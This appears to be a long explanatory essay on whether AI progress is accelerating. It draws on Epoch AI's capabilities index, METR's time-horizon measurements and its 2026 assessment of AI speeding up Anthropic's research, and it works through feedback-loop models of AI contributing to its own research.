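A straight-line forecast of compounding progress is too high at first only if the line is steeper than the early growth. Suppose that a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every two years, while an enthusiast expects it to rise by 5 every year. After four years, the enthusiast expects 21, but the effect is only 4. The forecast is about right after twelve years. After twenty, the enthusiast expects 101, but the effect is 1,024. The people who estimated past coronavirus cases made the same two errors, with estimates that were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

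Publicity could make people expect progress too soon. Farnam Street describes the "hype cycle", in which early success stories raise expectations, failures dash them, and the technology later becomes useful with little attention. Second Thoughts suggests that people instead expect too much because they can't see how large a problem is until they have solved part of it, and driverless cars fit both explanations.

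Amara's law fits forecasts of AI benchmarks badly. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU and MATH after only one year, when under the law they should have overestimated it. A defender could reply that Amara was talking about effects on society, not test scores. On that reading, Musk's prediction about robotaxis and Hinton's about radiologists support the claim that people overestimate short-run effects. The claim that people underestimate long-run effects is still untested in both cases, because we don't yet know whether driverless cars and medical AI will matter more than people expected in 2016 or 2019.

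The law is also very hard to refute, because the short run has no fixed length and a disappointing technology might still be in it. People also usually illustrate the law with technologies that eventually succeeded, such as the internet. But those who expected cheap nuclear electricity in the 1950s overestimated it in both the short run and the long run, since it later became two or three times as expensive.

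## Is AI progress accelerating, and is AI the cause?

AI could be improving faster because companies buy more computing power or have found a better training method, even if AI does none of the research. Evidence that progress has sped up therefore doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own improvement, which is a harder question to answer.

### Two measures of AI progress

Ordinary benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend. Models soon get nearly every question right, and researchers move on to a harder test whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody has built a test easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for 2025 models.

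Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is like comparing pupils who sat different exams. If some pupils took both an easy exam and a hard one, examiners can use their results to work out how much harder the second exam was, and then compare pupils who took only one of them. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty in the same way. It sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

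On a scale like this, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A model's chance of answering a question might rise from 50% to 73%, then to 88% and then to 95%. Each step multiplies the odds by about 2.7, although it raises the percentage by less than the step before.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take a skilled person anything from a second to around 30 hours. The formula, which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) set out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, can be written as:

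chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and s measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and s is 1, the model succeeds at 86% of ten-minute tasks and 14% of six-hour tasks. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works on them.

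The table shows some of METR's results, as listed in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Up to 8 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 30 minutes | 14 to 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 4½ hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 2 to 20 hours |

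METR's first report, in 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the index scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Of these, 17 had set a new record. Epoch fitted a line with one bend to those records and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

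With so few records, the speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the bend could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the bent line beat a straight one in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra parameters. METR's time horizon showed a similar but smaller change, growing 40% faster from October 2024, which is enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

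A bend is only one shape that acceleration can take. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the results of earlier AI models, checked how well the curve predicted results over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. This is stricter than asking which curve fits best, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

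Epoch tested four measures and found that three had accelerated: its own index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best predictions came from separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models scored higher from the start and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

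The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not focused on training for these conditions. But the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The three accelerating measures are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because they cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check, such as choosing a research topic or advising a client.

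Revenue depends less on which tasks are easy to grade. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. This is strong acceleration, but it could happen even if no individual company's growth rate increased. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

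Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. It can't grow more than tenfold a year unless one of the companies speeds up. Computing power accelerated in a similar way when faster-improving kinds of machine replaced slower-improving ones.

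### Why the choice of scale matters

Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. A time horizon that doubles every seven months accelerates weakly when measured in minutes, because each doubling adds more minutes than the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same growth is a straight line, which shows no acceleration. Epoch tested the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so the acceleration it found is strong acceleration, meaning that the doubling time got shorter.

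Percentage growth rates are meaningless for the capabilities index because its zero is arbitrary. An annual gain of 8.3 points is 6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points, but it would be 28% if Epoch had given that model 30 points and GPT-5 50. The change from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year is therefore only weak acceleration if we count points, but strong acceleration if we count the odds of solving a given problem, because each additional point multiplies those odds.

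Neither scale measures usefulness. A model that improves from 50% to 73% on some task may still be too unreliable to sell, while a later improvement from 95% to 98% could make it reliable enough.

### An S-curve through the same data

Ge and colleagues used METR's results to argue that AI progress might soon level off. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the last, was 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future.

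The two fits differ mainly because they treat errors differently. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so predicting 10 minutes for a model that manages 5 is as bad as predicting 320 for one that manages 160. Ge and colleagues minimise the squared error in minutes, so the second mistake counts about a thousand times as much as the first. Their curve therefore follows the latest models closely, and the early ones have almost no effect on it. It was typically off by about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential, but it had an extra parameter and was fitted to minimise this kind of error.

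The simplest reply is that models have since exceeded the curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this type reaches half its maximum at the inflection point, so the time horizons of about 100 minutes for the best models of mid-2025 imply a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, had an estimated time horizon of 289 minutes, though its plausible range extended well below 200. A year later, AI agents were often finishing tasks that would take a person a day or more.

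Ge and colleagues said they were showing how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth were, not offering a forecast of their own. In their second model, which is harder to refute, an AI model's ability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. The product of several S-curves can look exponential, as long as each new one begins before the last one flattens. Kurzweil explains progress in computing in much the same way, but he expects a new method to arrive whenever an old one reaches its limits, while Ge and colleagues see no guarantee of that.

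Their fit put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. If progress continues after that, a defender of the fit can always attribute it to another component, which might even be AI's help with research.

### What caused the change in 2024?

AI probably didn't cause the speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024. Programmers could already use AI to complete lines of code, but by METR's figures, the best models of early 2024 could handle only tasks that take people under ten minutes, so they could not have done much of a researcher's job. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for solving them.

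OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's best date for the bend. Part of this gap may come from Epoch's method, which required the two halves of its line to meet. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the best-fitting line of this kind may bend too early. METR's later date of October 2024 fits reasoning models better.

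Epoch AI is also cautious about attributing all of the acceleration to reasoning. Within a few months, companies began training models to reason, used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power on each answer. Any of these changes could have sped up progress, and people made all of them. Progress can therefore accelerate strongly for a year or two without AI speeding up AI research.

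### Does AI speed programmers up?

By 2025, AI tools could do much more of a programmer's work, and many programmers thought the tools made them faster. METR tested this with 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken them 19% longer when they could use AI.

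The sample was small and the developers knew their projects unusually well, so AI may have helped other programmers. But the trial shows that people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, even just after using it.

METR (2026) began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. If the developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the experiment will underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and its records of the time spent on tasks were unreliable for some developers. It concluded that the data were a poor guide to the size of the effect, but it thinks newer models do speed developers up.

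Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement of their own work. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers can be right, since people may use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Looking back, respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR's trial found that it was slowing developers down. The two groups did different work, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the higher figures too.

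### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on computing power, staffing and the benchmark results of unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

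METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was less precise in its overall estimate, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

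The earlier period in this comparison began at about the time of Epoch's bend, so the new speed-up would add to the one in 2024. We can't simply multiply the two speed-ups, because Epoch followed the best model from any company, while METR followed one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

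The evidence for acceleration also depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no other change in pace. But newer internal models continue the faster trend, which a single jump doesn't explain.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, roughly 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. But it thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Employees said AI mostly assisted human researchers and did not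 yet do much research entirely by itself.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

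Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

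METR's access gives its judgement more weight than an outsider's, and the team had not expected to find so much acceleration. But METR says the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up on tasks that are easy to check. To judge how much of the speed-up comes from AI, outsiders mostly have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

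### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capabilities depend both on training compute and on how efficiently the software uses it, and researchers mainly improve the software. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute half of the growth in capabilities. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast.

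Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of about four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, though the agreement adds little support for her estimate if those polls are as weak as METR thinks.

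A calculation from the amount of code gives a much lower figure. Anthropic reported producing about eight times as much code as before. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculates what this implies for a researcher's output if coding used to take half of their time. Under a standard economic model, in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much output. This estimate leaves out any help that AI gives with the other half of the job.

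By Cotra's reasoning, if researchers were 2.8 times as productive, software progress would be about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range. Either AI helps a great deal with work other than coding, or something else accounts for part of the acceleration.

Even 2.8 may be too high, since it's based on the assumption that each line of code is as valuable as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One commenter on Kwa's post says that faster coding lets people test more product ideas but doesn't help them come up with good ones more often. In the extreme case where every hour of coding needs an hour of other work, even infinitely fast coding could only double a researcher's useful output.

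Computing power for experiments may be the missing cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become faster, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their extra ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling software progress would therefore take about seven times as much labour if computing power for experiments stayed the same, but only three times as much if that computing power also tripled.

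In this example, the extra labour alone would have made software progress about 1.8 times as fast, which accounts for only 40% of the increase from one to three times. Tadepalli similarly estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. Part of the disagreement with METR is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the whole increase. But if someone restricted the supply of chips, most of that increase would disappear, however good the AI was.

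### When AI joins the research workforce

We can't infer from a faster pace this year that the pace will keep rising. In Jones's model, a sudden increase in research effort speeds up progress only for a while, because faster progress makes new ideas harder to find sooner. Suppose that software efficiency has been doubling every year, that β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, and that AI suddenly doubles the pace. If AI gives no further help and the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, half of the speed-up would wear off in about 14 months.

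The pace can keep rising if each improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce. Suppose AI does all the research and A is the efficiency of its software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the feedback exponent is 1 + λ − β, as in the earlier example of a workforce that doubles whenever technology does. This exceeds 1, the threshold for strong acceleration, whenever λ, which measures how much extra researchers add, is greater than β.

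Limited computing power lowers λ. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power for experiments raises output by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, so λ is 0.55. If computing power grows in step with the number of researchers, λ is 1. The table shows how much this difference in λ matters for different values of β.

| β | Feedback exponent with fixed computing power | Each doubling takes | Feedback exponent if computing power keeps up | Each doubling takes |
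|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 22% less time than the last | 1.8 | 43% less time |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 3% less time | 1.5 | 29% less time |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 19% more time | 1.2 | 13% less time |
| 1.2 | 0.35 | 57% more time | 0.8 | 15% more time |

The first row uses Jones's value for computer chips. Nobody knows whether AI software has a similar β, and the middle rows show how much the result depends on it. With a β of 0.8, progress slows if computing power stays fixed and speeds up if computing power keeps up with the researchers.

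AI could also help design better chips, which would create a second loop. The number of AI researchers that can run depends on both the chips and the software, so if both become twice as good, four times as many can run. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8 for each technology. Improving either one alone gives a feedback exponent of 0.7, which means weak acceleration, while improving both gives 1.2, which means strong acceleration. The chip loop is slower, however, because companies have to build factories and make the chips before anyone can use them.

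All of this assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still do an essential part of it, each additional AI researcher will add less. In a model where AI and human work can partly replace each other, and AI contributes a share s of research labour, the feedback exponent is 1 + λs − β. With fixed computing power and a β of 0.5, AI would have to contribute more than 90% of the labour for the exponent to exceed 1. If computing power kept up, the threshold would fall to half. According to METR's interviews, AI at Anthropic still mostly assists people, so the company may have sped up substantially without yet having a self-sustaining feedback loop.

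Cotra thinks that researchers will probably get faster and faster as AI improves, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. thezvi extrapolates to fully self-improving AI in less than a year, but lists ways this could fail, such as errors in the estimates or new bottlenecks. One doubling of the pace is too little evidence for such a forecast, because a single increase in AI's help and the start of a self-sustaining loop would look much the same in the first year. After that, the pace should fall back if researchers stop getting faster, as in the 14-month example, but should keep rising if the loop sustains itself, even if computing power grows no faster.

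METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

### How long each round takes

A company has to finish a better model before that model can help with research. The time this takes is the generation time described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and it limits how quickly progress can accelerate, even when the feedback loop is strong.

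Suppose a company spends a month on research for each new model, then three months on training and testing. It can complete three rounds a year. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, each round still takes 3.1 months, and even instant research would allow only four rounds a year. If every round doubled the models' capabilities, the yearly improvement would rise from eightfold to at most sixteenfold.

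Better AI could get past this limit by finding more improvements in each round, so that every new model was a bigger step than the last. It could also make training more efficient and therefore shorter, or improve the tools around an existing model, which may take days instead of months. But some ideas can only be tested by running experiments at full size, and faster thinking does not shorten those experiments.
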